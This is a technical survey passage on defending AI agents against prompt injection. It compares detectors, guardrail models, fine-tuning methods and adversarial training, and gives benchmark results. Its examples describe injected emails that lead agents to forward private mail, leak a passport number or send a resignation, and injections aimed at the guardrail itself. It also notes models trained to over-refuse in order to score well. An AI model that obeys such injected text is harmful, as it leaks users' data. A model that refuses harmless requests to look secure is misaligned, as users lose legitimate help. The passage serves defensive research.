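Every text classifier depends on injected text looking different from legitimate text, and on future injections resembling those in the training set. The second condition fails gradually. For example, Prompt Guard's recall dropped from over 99% on familiar data to 71.4% on an unfamiliar set. Retraining helps with this, but injected text that looks legitimate is a harder problem.

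An email asking the reader to send the March invoices to an outside accountant may be a real request that the user wants her agent to handle, or an injection in the same words. A classifier whose only input is the email must give it the same score either way, and more training data won't change this. If 2% of an office's harmless emails ask for a document, a detector that catches hostile requests with the same wording must flag those harmless emails too. Its false positive rate then can't be lower than about 2%, or 20,000 false alarms per million harmless emails.

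In 2024 Meta noted that an input can be benign or malicious depending on its use within an application. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 classifier then dropped the injection label, which Meta had found "too broad to be useful", and detects only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. Chennabasappa and colleagues explain that the broader version raised too many false alarms when it had no information about what the user wanted.

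The narrower target makes the detector far more precise, and it still catches the crude attacks that unskilled attackers copy from each other. But the detector no longer targets injections phrased as polite, ordinary requests. On WARD's test set, Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms but caught only 9.4% of the injections. To catch the rest, a detector needs the user's request as input, which WARD uses and guardrail models can use too.

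## Using a second language model as a guardrail

A classifier that reads only an email can't distinguish a legitimate request for invoices from a malicious one with the same wording. A guardrail model can do better because a developer can also give it the user's request, the agent's proposed function call, and the agent's written reasoning. If the user only asked for a summary, the guardrail can justifiably block any call that sends invoices.

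Most of the guardrails below are ordinary chat models with a prompt that tells them what to look for, so a developer can build one without training data. They are slower and more expensive than a small encoder, and they may be vulnerable to injection themselves.

### What the guardrail gets to see

In the running email example, the user wants a summary but the agent proposes to forward her private mail. A guardrail's input determines what it can detect here.

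| Input | Question for the guardrail | In the email case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result | Does this text contain an injection? | It finds the forwarding instruction | It can't tell whether the user would welcome an instruction |
| Tool result and agent's response | Does the response obey the text? | The proposed call matches the email's instruction | It flags agents that rightly act on an email |
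| User's request and agent's response | Does the action follow from the request? | Forwarding mail doesn't follow from a request for a summary | It can't check details that come from the email |
| Agent's reasoning and actions | Has the agent left the user's goal? | The reasoning may show the agent adopting the email's goal | A hijacked model wrote the reasoning |

If the guardrail model receives the agent's response along with the tool result, it doesn't have to flag injections that the agent ignored. But users sometimes want the agent to follow instructions in an email, and the guardrail's input then looks much like it would in an attack.

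Hiding the tool result from the guardrail keeps the attacker's words from reaching it directly. Shi, Lin and colleagues, who tested this on Google's Gemini models, point out that the attacker then needs a two-step injection, which makes the agent write something into its function call that in turn misleads the guardrail. They suggest redacting or paraphrasing parts of the call to make this harder.

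The drawback is that the guardrail can't check anything that depends on the email. In one of their examples, the user asks the agent to read her mail and forward work emails to her work account, and an injection makes the agent forward them to the attacker instead. Because she asked for emails to be forwarded, the call looks plausible unless the guardrail knows her work address. The guardrail may also block a legitimate call if the reason for it is in the email, since the call then looks unrelated to the request. Vague requests make this worse. The guardrail can rule out nearly every action if the request is "Summarise my email", but hardly any if it is "deal with my inbox".

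### Finding and removing the injected passage

The simplest guardrail reads each tool result before the agent does. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prompt a chat model to check whether a tool result contains an injection and, if so, to copy out the injected passage. Software deletes that passage and passes the rest to the agent. Because chat models often change spacing or punctuation when they copy text, the software searches for the copied words in order and allows any characters between them. In the email case, the agent would receive the email without the forwarding instruction and summarise the rest.

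The PromptArmor paper tests its guardrail on AgentDojo, using GPT-4.1 agents and four fixed attack templates. Its attack success rate (ASR) counts an attacker's goal as reached if any of the four templates worked. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of poisoned tool results that the guardrail missed.

| Guardrail model | FPR | FNR | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
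| GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 76.4% | 0.1% |

In this test, more than half of the attacks succeeded when GPT-4.1 was the agent, but it missed about one poisoned text in 800 when it was the guardrail. A model can evidently recognise an injection when that is its only task and still follow the same injection while doing another task.

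Removing injected text also keeps the agent useful during an attack. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a GPT-4o guardrail that ended the run whenever it found an injection. It raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and cut average attack success from 16.1% to 1.3%, but the agent completed only 20.8% of the attacked tasks, against 69.1% with no defence. With PromptArmor and a capable guardrail model, the agent completed more attacked tasks than it did undefended. PromptArmor's FPRs are also low, though even GPT-4o's 0.07% is about twice the one-in-3,000 target worked out earlier for an agent that reads 30 tool results per task. A false alarm does less harm with PromptArmor, since the agent loses a passage and carries on.

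The guardrail has to be a fairly large model. Shi, Zhu and colleagues tested three sizes of the open Qwen3 model, each with and without written reasoning before the answer. Without reasoning, the version with 0.6 billion parameters wrongly flagged 62.6% of clean tool results, and with reasoning it missed 75.7% of poisoned ones. At 8 billion parameters, reasoning cut the share of poisoned results it missed from 26.6% to 15.8%. At 32 billion, both error rates were close to zero with or without reasoning.

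The prompt's wording matters most for weak models. GPT-3.5 could not interpret the term "prompt injection" and missed 60.2% of poisoned texts. Adding a definition to the prompt cut the false negative rate to 15.7% but raised the false positive rate from 0.06% to 11.2%. Shi, Lin and colleagues saw similar sensitivity when they asked Gemini to check for injections itself. Three descriptions of prompt injection gave detection rates between 22.8% and 81.6%.

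These results may overstate how well PromptArmor handles new attacks, because recent models may have been trained on AgentDojo's well-known templates. Shi, Zhu and colleagues checked whether GPT-4.1 could complete AgentDojo samples from their opening words, and its completions were close to the original text for only 3.5% of them. But the test detects memorised passages, and a model could learn the general style of the templates without memorising any. GPT-3.5, the only guardrail they identify as older than AgentDojo, did worst, but it is also the weakest model.

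In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the static test with other agents. PromptArmor reduced average attack success from 16.9% to 0.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15.5% to 1.1% on Llama 3.3 70B, better than most of the trained classifiers they tried. But they also found a text that got past it, which contained no override phrases and presented the export of a company's chat messages as a routine audit step after hiring someone. A guardrail that reads only the tool result has little evidence that this is an attack, because companies do have audit procedures.

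### Checking the action against the data or the request

Shi, Lin and colleagues compared two classifiers that read the agent's response. Their retrieved-data classifier, a separate model, also reads the untrusted data and judges whether the response follows instructions in the data. Their user-instruction classifier reads the user's request and the response, but not the untrusted data, and judges whether the response is plausible. They also tried self-reflection, in which the agent's own model looks for an injection.

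The tests used Gemini 2.0 and 500 examples. The user asks for a summary of a calendar invitation, and the attacker wants a function call that contains the user's passport number. Three automated methods, Actor Critic, TAP and Beam Search, wrote the injections against the undefended model. The first two produce fluent language, while Beam Search adds strings of random tokens. An attack counts as successful if the agent obeyed it and the judge missed it. Each figure is for the best injection that the method found.

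| Defence | ASR, Actor Critic | ASR, Beam Search | ASR, TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | 68.2% | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Self-reflection | 44.2% | 21.2% | 18.0% |
| User-instruction classifier | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The user-instruction classifier did far better than the others, and it still did well when the same team adapted the attacks to it. But this scenario suits it well, because nobody who asks for a summary of an invitation expects the agent to put a passport number in a function call. Shi, Lin and colleagues say that the method works when the attacker's goal is obviously different from the user's. They didn't measure how often it flags legitimate calls, so its ASR can't show whether it would be tolerable in a product.

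The researchers measured false alarms for the retrieved-data classifier in earlier experiments on Gemini 1.5. They had the agent summarise 1,000 spam emails with 10 different prompts each, for 10,000 harmless cases. The classifier flagged 82.1% of them with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent and 31.1% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Self-reflection flagged 0% and 2%, respectively. In these experiments the classifier read the whole prompt, including the conversation history, and was mostly ShieldGemma, a Google model trained to detect harmful content. The researchers think the classifier reacted to the spam itself, and recommend fine-tuning a judge specifically on injections.

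Another of their experiments supports that explanation. With the smaller Gemma 2 as the agent and ordinary emails as the harmless set, ShieldGemma raised no false alarms and caught 91% of Beam Search attacks and 82% of Actor Critic attacks. The agent had also changed, so the choice of emails may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a developer who tested only on ordinary emails would have missed the problem with spam, which every real mailbox receives.

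### Reading the agent's reasoning

AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit, also examines the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. It tries to detect when the agent's plan has drifted from what the user wanted. In the email case, the agent might write that the email requires it to send the private messages to an outside address, and a guardrail could flag that before the agent produces the call. Reading the reasoning may also help with the forwarding example, because it can show where a strange address came from.

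Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend full checks for agents that handle sensitive data or take critical actions. They say the method needs a large, capable model because smaller ones reason too poorly to judge what an agent is trying to do. To reduce cost, they are exploring checks that run only in high-stakes situations and smaller models trained to imitate the large one.

AlignmentCheck relies on reasoning from a model that the attacker may already control. He et al. raise this problem with asking an agent to explain its actions, since a compromised model can produce a false justification for a malicious call. AlignmentCheck reads reasoning written before the action, which is better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards. But an injection can supply a false reason in advance, such as a claim that the summary tool won't work until the agent has verified the account. The agent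 may accept this claim and repeat it in its reasoning, which makes the call look like a step towards the user's goal.

### Two advocates and a judge

One possible remedy for a single judge model's false alarms is to also give it an argument that the text is harmless. In CourtGuard, one model generates an argument that a text is an injection, another generates an argument that it is harmless, and a third classifies the text using both arguments. Wu and Maslowski (2025) compared CourtGuard with a single judge, using three models small enough to run on a local computer. The attacks were 5,000 emails from a public injection contest, and the harmless texts were 330 sentences from NotInject, which is built around words common in attacks.

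| Model | Attacks caught: single judge | Attacks caught: CourtGuard | Harmless passed: single judge | Harmless passed: CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 58.5% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 90.6% | 94.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% |

CourtGuard let through more harmless texts than the single judge with two of the models and the same share with the third. This gain was much smaller than the loss in detection. With Llama, the false alarm rate fell by 4 percentage points, but recall fell by 45. A developer could get a similar trade-off by setting a single judge to flag fewer texts, so the result doesn't show that the debate improved the model's judgement. Wu and Maslowski conclude that the single judge is the better detector overall. They tuned the prompts on Gemma alone, using 19 examples, which may have put the other two models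 at a disadvantage.

The CourtGuard paper suggests that a single judge often settles on a verdict in its first sentence, so its answer draws on what it learned about injections in training. CourtGuard's judge instead has to weigh two written arguments, which small models aren't very good at. If this is right, larger models might gain more from the procedure.

### A secret that the detector should repeat

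The guardrails described so far assess a text or an action. Known-answer detection instead tests whether the text takes control of a model. The software gives a model a secret key, tells it to repeat the key, and adds the untrusted text after the instruction. If the text is harmless, the model repeats the key. If the text contains an injection, the model may follow it and leave out the key, which the software treats as a sign of attack. In the email case, the model would try to forward some mail or write about forwarding it, but it has no tools, so the only effect is the missing key.

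This works only if the injection steers the detector. A model that resists injections well would repeat the key regardless and miss the attack. *DataSentinel* (2025) therefore trains the detector to be more easily hijacked than an ordinary model. In outline, the training solves

$$\min_\theta \Big[\, L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \max_{z}\, L_{\text{inj}}(\theta, z) \,\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the detector's weights and $z$ for an injection. $L_{\text{clean}}$ is large when the detector fails to repeat the key on harmless text. $L_{\text{inj}}$ is large when it does repeat the key although the text contains $z$. The inner step searches for injections that would still hijack an agent but leave the detector able to repeat the key. The outer step adjusts the weights so that those injections make it fail. Solving such a minimax problem exactly is very hard, so the training alternates between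 the two steps.

The paper's own tests covered seven text-processing tasks, nine injected tasks, six language models and nine attacks. The false positive rate was close to 0, and the false negative rate was at most 7%. The earlier version without special training had a false positive rate of up to 10% and missed up to 21% of attacks written by automated search.

DataSentinel did much worse on agents. Shi, Zhu and colleagues measured an FPR of 0.1% on AgentDojo but an FNR of 48.8%. In He and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it lowered average attack success only from 16.9% to 14.0%, and it did especially badly on injections written to look like messages from the user. Much of the drop is probably because agents' tool results, and the actions attackers want agents to take, differ a lot from the tasks in DataSentinel's own tests.

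The method also assumes that the attacker can't design a text to pass the test. Changing the key for every text is easy, but the attacker doesn't need to know the key. He needs a text that steers the agent and still lets the detector repeat the key, and the minimax training is meant to make such texts rare. *DataSentinel* reports good results against three adaptive attacks, provided that the injected task differs from the user's. If the user asks the agent to pay the latest invoice and the attacker has sent a fake one, the text may contain no separate task.

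### Running the agent without the user's request

MELON uses the agent itself for the experiment. Zhu and colleagues start from the idea that a hijacked agent's next action depends mostly on the tool results and hardly at all on what the user asked for. In symbols,

$$P(a \mid u, h, o) \approx P(a \mid o)$$

where $a$ is the next action, $u$ the user's request, $h$ the agent's earlier actions and $o$ the tool results. One can test this by taking the request away and seeing whether the agent still wants to do the same thing. In the email case:

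1. The agent fetches the newest email and proposes its next action as usual. The software holds any function calls for the moment.
2. The software runs the same model again on the same tool results. It replaces the user's request with a neutral one, which asks for a summary of the content and tells the model to carry out any instructions in it. It also leaves out the record of earlier actions.
3. In this masked run, the model reads the injection and proposes forwarding the private mail. The software stores that call in a list and never executes it.
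4. The software compares each call from the original run with every call on the list. It turns a description of each call into a vector and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity of two vectors exceeds 0.8. For emails, it compares the recipients and ignores the message text.
5. Both runs propose sending mail to the same stranger, so the software stops the agent.

If the user had asked the agent to forward the email to her sister, the original run would propose forwarding it and the masked run wouldn't, so there would be no alarm. There is also no alarm if the injection works only in the masked run, and the agent continues with the summary. The list is needed because a hijacked agent may finish the user's task before turning to the attacker's, while the masked run goes straight to the attacker's, so comparing only the latest step would miss the match.

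Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with four fixed attacks. On GPT-4o, it reduced the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.2%, but also reduced benign utility from 80.4% to 68.0%. Comparing function calls instead of whole responses lowered the success rate of the strongest attack from 17.3% to 1.0%. Varying the similarity threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 made almost no difference.

MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 ordinary tasks, a false positive rate of 9.3%. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to a real security risk. They have a point, but the user did ask for the list to be done and will be annoyed if the agent refuses. Another defence, by He and colleagues, excludes such requests from its scope because anyone who can edit the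 list can make the agent do anything.

Of 66 attacks that MELON missed, 73% achieved their goal through text, for example by having the agent recommend an expensive purchase, so there was no suspicious tool call to compare. In another 15%, the original run reused information already in the tool results while the masked run fetched it again, so the calls didn't match. In the rest, the model invented information or called functions that didn't exist.

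The paper's title calls MELON provable, which needs some care. The proof concerns a larger version that averages the similarity scores from $n$ masked runs with different neutral requests. If an attack's expected score is $\mu_V$ and the alarm threshold is $\theta$, the chance of missing it is at most

$$e^{-2n(\mu_V-\theta)^2}$$

With $\mu_V = 0.7$, $\theta = 0.5$ and 100 runs, the bound is about 0.03% (the paper prints 0.018%). It holds only if the runs' errors are independent, which is doubtful because all 100 use the same model on the same poisoned text. It also treats $\mu_V$ as fixed, but a competent attacker would try to lower it. In tests by He and colleagues, attackers who knew the defence could usually beat the ordinary version of MELON.

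Its static results also vary between teams. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, Zhu and colleagues report an average ASR of 1.3%, while He and colleagues report 10.5%. The undefended rates differ too, so the set-ups weren't the same. He and colleagues mention that this Llama model often writes slightly malformed function calls, which might distort a comparison between two runs.

AttriGuard, He and colleagues' own defence, reverses the experiment. The second run keeps the user's request and the record of earlier actions, but another model rewrites the tool results so that they keep their facts and no longer read as instructions. Structured data becomes plain sentences, and "you should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. AttriGuard allows a tool call only if the second run proposes an equivalent one. In the email case, the agent in the second run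 reads that the email says someone should forward private messages, and it only writes the summary.

AttriGuard stopped all four static attacks on every AgentDojo agent in the paper's main comparison. Compared with no defence, benign utility fell from 59.8% to 54.4% on Llama but rose on Gemini. When AttriGuard blocks a tool call, it returns an empty result with a warning, so the agent can continue with the user's task. The agent still works from the original tool results, because running it on only the rewritten results lowered benign utility from 70.6% to 61.8% in a separate test on GPT-4.1-mini.

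### Latency and cost

He and colleagues timed complete AgentDojo tasks under one of the static attacks. PIGuard, a small encoder, is included for comparison.

| Defence | Seconds per task, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Seconds per task, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 14.2 |
| PIGuard | 6.7 | 11.8 |
| PromptArmor | 21.1 | 17.7 |
| DataSentinel | 25.8 | 17.4 |
| MELON | 16.6 | 29.5 |
| AttriGuard | 32.4 | 41.2 |

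PromptArmor added between 3 and 10 seconds per task. PIGuard seems to speed the agent up, mainly because the agent has less to do when a defence stops it early. The same effect probably makes MELON look faster than it is on Gemini. Most real tasks contain no attack, so the agent runs to the end and every check adds time. A developer should therefore time ordinary tasks separately.

MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls. Zhu and colleagues say that the masked run can proceed alongside the original and should add little delay, but on Llama the measured time also doubled. A guardrail can run in parallel only if its input is ready. PromptArmor has to finish before the agent reads the tool result, and a judge that reads the agent's response has to wait for it. Wu and Maslowski note that CourtGuard can run alongside an application that doesn't alter anything, since the software can discard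 the output if CourtGuard detects an injection. They also report that a local model can take several seconds per classification, compared with about 0.02 seconds for a specialised classifier with 395 million parameters.

### Can an attacker inject the guardrail?

The oldest objection to guardrail models is that they are language models too, so a text can contain one instruction for the agent and another for the guardrail. WARD had this weakness, as shown by its poor recall before its developers trained it on text aimed at the guardrail. Chennabasappa and colleagues list the same risk for AlignmentCheck.

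The main way to protect the guardrail itself from injection is to restrict what it reads. AlignmentCheck reads the agent's reasoning and actions but no direct tool outputs, and Prompt Guard first scans that input for known injection patterns. Gemini's user-instruction classifier doesn't read the retrieved data either. Restricting the input is the strongest of the protections because the attacker can't send text directly to the guardrail. A two-step injection is still possible, in which the attacker's text gets into the agent's output and reaches the guardrail from there. The agent's reasoning can carry more of that text than a function call can, because the agent may quote an email at length while it reasons.

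Running the guardrail on a different model from the agent should also help, since the attacker then needs a text that works on both. The evidence for this is weak. In the PromptArmor tests, GPT-4.1 guarded an agent that also ran on GPT-4.1, and no attack succeeded. However, the attacks were static templates that addressed only the agent, so they hardly tested whether an attacker could persuade the guardrail. PromptArmor did clearly worse in He and colleagues' adaptive tests.

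A fixed output format limits what a hijacked guardrail can do. Shi, Lin and colleagues' retrieved-data classifier compares the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" and ignores any other output. An injection can't make this classifier send mail or leak data, but a wrong "no" would still let the attack through. PromptArmor's output is less restricted, because it specifies which words the software deletes. A mistaken or manipulated guardrail could remove the part of an email that the user most needed, so a developer should limit how much it may delete and keep the original for the user to read.

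## Fine-tuning the agent's model to ignore injected instructions

Classifiers and guardrails leave the agent's own model unchanged, so that model may well follow any injection that gets past them. Adversarial fine-tuning changes the model itself. If it works, the agent in the email example reads the instruction to forward private mail but carries on with the summary. Fine-tuning adds no delay because no second model has to run beside the agent. But a mistake in the training can affect every task the agent does.

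### Marking untrusted text in the prompt

The simplest ways to encourage a model to ignore injected instructions need no training. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, marks text that may come from an untrusted source. In the version that Shi and colleagues tested on Gemini, the software inserts marker tokens throughout the tool result, and the prompt tells the model not to trust instructions between them. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool result, so that the last instruction the model reads is the user's own. Both techniques require only some extra tokens.

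Spotlighting was only marginally effective against injections that Shi and colleagues had optimised on an undefended Gemini 2.0. Describing prompt injection, with examples, before the tool result was also only marginally effective. A warning after the tool result not to reveal private information worked much better. The position of the text seems to explain much of the difference, and sandwiching is based on the same reasoning. The warning is a drawback when users want an agent to share private information with someone they trust.

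Attackers later adapted to spotlighting and sandwiching and beat both defences more than 95% of the time, according to Narisetty and colleagues. This isn't very surprising, because a sentence in the prompt about markers is one more instruction, and the model wasn't trained to give it priority over the others.

### StruQ: giving the markers a fixed meaning

StruQ uses reserved separator tokens, which only the software may write, to mark where the trusted instruction ends and the untrusted data begins. To teach the model what these tokens mean, the developer fine-tunes it on samples that have an instruction in the data part and a target response that ignores it. For example, if the task is to summarise an email that contains an injected instruction, the target is an ordinary summary.

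Researchers have since generalised the separators to message types. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat format that puts the user's request in one type of message and untrusted data in another. The second type can be a new role, called "input", or the tool role that many APIs already have. A library function turns the messages into a single string for the model and must prevent text in the data from closing its own message and opening a trusted one.

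Fine-tuning a model to ignore injected instructions is the closest that model training has come to the parameterised query, which separates commands from data. However, the model has only learned a strong tendency to keep the two separate, whereas a database enforces the separation.

### SecAlign: preferring one response to another

StruQ's training raises the probability of the right response but doesn't directly lower the probability of the wrong one. SecAlign trains on both. Its successor, Meta SecAlign, builds each training pair as follows:

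1. Take a request with some data, such as a request to summarise an email about a postponed meeting.
2. Pick another request at random from the same dataset, say for a poem about rivers, and insert it at the beginning or end of the email.
3. Give the undefended model the original request and the clean email. Its summary becomes the desired response, $y_w$.
4. Give the undefended model the second request alone. Its poem becomes the undesired response, $y_l$.

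Nobody has to write or label a response by hand. Training then minimises the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a general method for teaching a model to favour one response over another:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input containing the injection, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole response $y$, and $\pi_0$ is the same probability under the undefended model. The function $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. The loss falls as the summary becomes more likely and the poem less likely, relative to the undefended model.

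Suppose, for illustration, that the undefended model, given the poisoned email, assigns the summary a log-probability of −60 and the poem −20, so it strongly favours the poem. The two models are identical when training starts, so the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose training then moves the summary to −50 and the poem to −40. The expression in brackets is now $0.1 \times (10 + 20) = 3$, and the loss falls to about 0.05, but the poem is still $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely than the summary.

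Chen and colleagues think this is a fault. DPO keeps a model close to its starting point to protect its general abilities, but here the starting point is a model that obeys injections. Their own loss, SecPO, differs only in computing the undefended model's probabilities on the clean email. A model that ignored injections perfectly would respond to the injected email as the undefended model responds to the clean one, so SecPO compares the model being trained with the behaviour the developer wants.

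Suppose that, on the clean email, the undefended model assigns log-probabilities of −45 to the summary and −90 to the poem. The bracket becomes $0.1 \times (-5 - 50) = -5.5$ and the loss is about 5.5. The training step for this pair points in the same direction as before but is about 21 times larger. Under either loss, real training changes the log-probabilities much more than in this example. In one pair of runs on the same data, DPO lowered the log-probability of insecure responses to about −400 and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

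### Meta SecAlign on agents

Meta SecAlign extends the method to agents by putting tool results in the "input" role. The training samples are ordinary text tasks with no tool calls, so the model has to generalise from them to tool use. Chen and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. All the attacks in this table were fixed in advance.

| Test | Undefended | Meta SecAlign recipe |
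|---|---|---|
| ASR, SEP (text tasks, any of six templates) | 98.9% | 2.9% |
| ASR, AgentDojo | 26.9% | 2.2% |
| ASR, AgentDyn | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| ASR, DTaP-Bench (agents in 12 domains) | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| Benign utility, AgentDojo | 89.7% | 87.6% |
| Benign utility, AgentDyn | 71.7% | 76.7% |
| Mean of six general benchmarks | 88.9% | 88.4% |

The resistance learned in fine-tuning carried over to AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but the training barely helped on DTaP-Bench, which uses stronger injections. A low attack success rate on static attacks may therefore mean only that those attacks resemble the crude ones in the training data. The AgentDojo runs with and without fine-tuning also both used sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the tool results, so comparing them shows what fine-tuning adds to that defence.

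The changes in utility are too small to mean much. The model completed two fewer of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and three more of AgentDyn's 60.

### The instruction hierarchy

StruQ and SecAlign separate two kinds of text, trusted and untrusted. In 2024, Eric Wallace and others at OpenAI proposed a ranking with more levels, called the instruction hierarchy. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) summarises it as ranking system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. OpenAI's current version also has a separate level for the developer. Training teaches the model to follow the higher-ranked message when two conflict. In the email example, the forwarding order arrives in a tool result, at the bottom of the ranking, and conflicts with what the user asked for.

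The extra levels also cover direct injection. The ranking lets the model follow lower-ranked instructions that don't conflict with higher-ranked ones. This is closer to what users want than ignoring all lower-ranked instructions, but it is harder to train because the model has to identify conflicts.

According to Shi and colleagues, Wallace and his co-authors found that the training caused little loss of ability on ordinary tasks. The security results were weaker. In two benchmarks that Narisetty and colleagues cite, attacks that had not been adapted to the training still scored 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 against GPT-4o-mini.

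Later researchers have tried to help the model keep track of the ranking. *Seeing Through Conflicts* describes a method that gives instructions from different levels different embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model), so the model's representation of an instruction includes its source. Another project tests hierarchies of up to 12 levels in agent tasks.

### Training against the worst injection

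All the training data described so far contains injections that someone chose beforehand. Adversarial training in the strict sense has a more ambitious objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(u,d)}\Big[\max_{z \in Z} L(\theta;\, u,\, d + z)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $u$ for the user's request, $d$ for a clean tool result and $d+z$ for the same result with the injection $z$ inserted. $Z$ is the set of injections the attacker may write, for example any text below a certain length in the body of an email. The loss $L$ is large when the model follows the injection or fails at the user's task. For each training task, the inner step searches for the worst injection in $Z$. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that worst loss, averaged over all tasks.

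For image classifiers, $Z$ is a set of small changes to the pixels, and the classifier's gradients show which changes raise the loss most. Text consists of discrete tokens, which makes the search far slower, and there are too many possible emails to try them all. Developers can therefore only approximate the inner maximum.

Training on a fixed collection of injections is the approximation that takes the least compute. The worst loss over the collection can never exceed the worst loss over the whole of $Z$, and it may be much lower, so a model can resist every injection in the collection and still follow one that is missing from it. The collection also stays the same while the model changes, whereas a developer who searches for injections during training can find ones that still work on the current version of the model.

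Chen and colleagues used ordinary API models to search for injections to train against. For each training sample, an attacker model proposes eight injections, the model in training responds to each, and a judge model scores how far each response went towards the injected goal. The attacker then receives the best injection and the judge's comments, and the cycle repeats 30 times before the weights change. This makes 240 attempts for each of 19,157 samples, or about 4.6 million in total. Running many attempts in parallel kept the training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 18 hours on 16 data-centre GPUs.

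They also saved the injections this search found and trained the larger Qwen model on them without a new search. This training took seven hours on eight GPUs. The saved injections are again a fixed collection, but a much stronger one. The table separates the effect of the stronger injections from that of the SecPO loss.

| Model and test | DPO, simple injections (Meta SecAlign) | DPO, searched injections | SecPO, searched injections |
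|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B: ASR, Genetic | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama 8B: ASR, TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama 8B: ASR, PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Llama 8B: AlpacaEval2 utility | 24.0% | 19.4% | 23.7% |
| Qwen 27B: ASR, Genetic | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 27B: ASR, TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen 27B: ASR, PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen 27B: AlpacaEval2 utility | 81.6% | 81.9% | 82.9% |

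The attacks here adapt to the trained model. Genetic and TAP make up to 800 attempts per case. PISmith makes 10, but first trains an attacker specifically for the model under test. The defence fails a case if any attempt works. Meta SecAlign looked nearly perfect on the static SEP test, with an ASR of 2.9% on Qwen, but these figures show that the static result guaranteed little against adaptive attacks. Independent attackers have had similar success against StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign.

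Both changes helped, and on Qwen the new loss accounted for much of the improvement against the two search attacks. Training on saved injections protected Qwen about as well as training with a live search protected Llama, which is useful for anyone without the resources to run the search. In agent tests, the Genetic attack succeeded in 7 of 80 AgentDojo cases against the same Qwen model, compared with 63 with Meta SecAlign. None of the three attack methods appeared in training, though all three use language models to write the injections, as the training search did. The results are very recent, and the defence's own developers ran the tests.

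### Attackers that learn during training

OpenAI also trains the attacker. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to attack its Atlas browser agent. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for attempts that succeed. While it reasons, the attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises its draft. This gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outside attackers, which can't see the agent's reasoning.

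In one attack OpenAI found, the user had asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model on attacks like this, concentrating on those that still worked, and shipped it to all Atlas users in December 2025. OpenAI's post describes the process but gives no attack success rates from before or after, so it doesn't show how much safer Atlas became.

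The next published step was *IH-Challenge* (2026), in which Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-5-Mini to follow the instruction hierarchy while an attacker generated new cases. Each case has a rule in a high-ranking message, such as never to reveal a secret number, and a slot in a lower-ranking message for the attacker to fill. Ordinary code can check whether the response broke the rule. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and Guo and colleagues report minimal loss of capability.

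They also explain why this kind of training is difficult. A model may break a rule because it is bad at following instructions, even if it ranked them correctly. It can also learn to refuse too much, which earns a good security score even if the model hasn't learned to rank instructions. Automatic checks can make this worse. In a similar set-up, an attacker won by asking for a reply in Chinese, because the checking code counted Chinese characters as a breach of a rule against symbols. A model trained on that case would learn to refuse a harmless request.

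That example comes from Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, who describe OpenAI's largest effort of this kind. They train an attacker and several defenders at the same time:

1. The software starts a normal agent task and interrupts it at a point where a stranger could have written something, such as an email body or part of a web page.
2. The attacker receives a goal, such as leaking simulated private data, and tries out injections on the defender before submitting one.
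3. Checks reject any injection that changes something a real attacker couldn't change.
4. The defender resumes its task with the injection in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it reached its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
6. Both models update, and the next round begins.

Without a reward for finishing the task, the defender could win by doing nothing. Training with several defenders also matters, because an attacker facing only one tended to settle on a narrow class of tricks, and that defender then learned little about other attacks.

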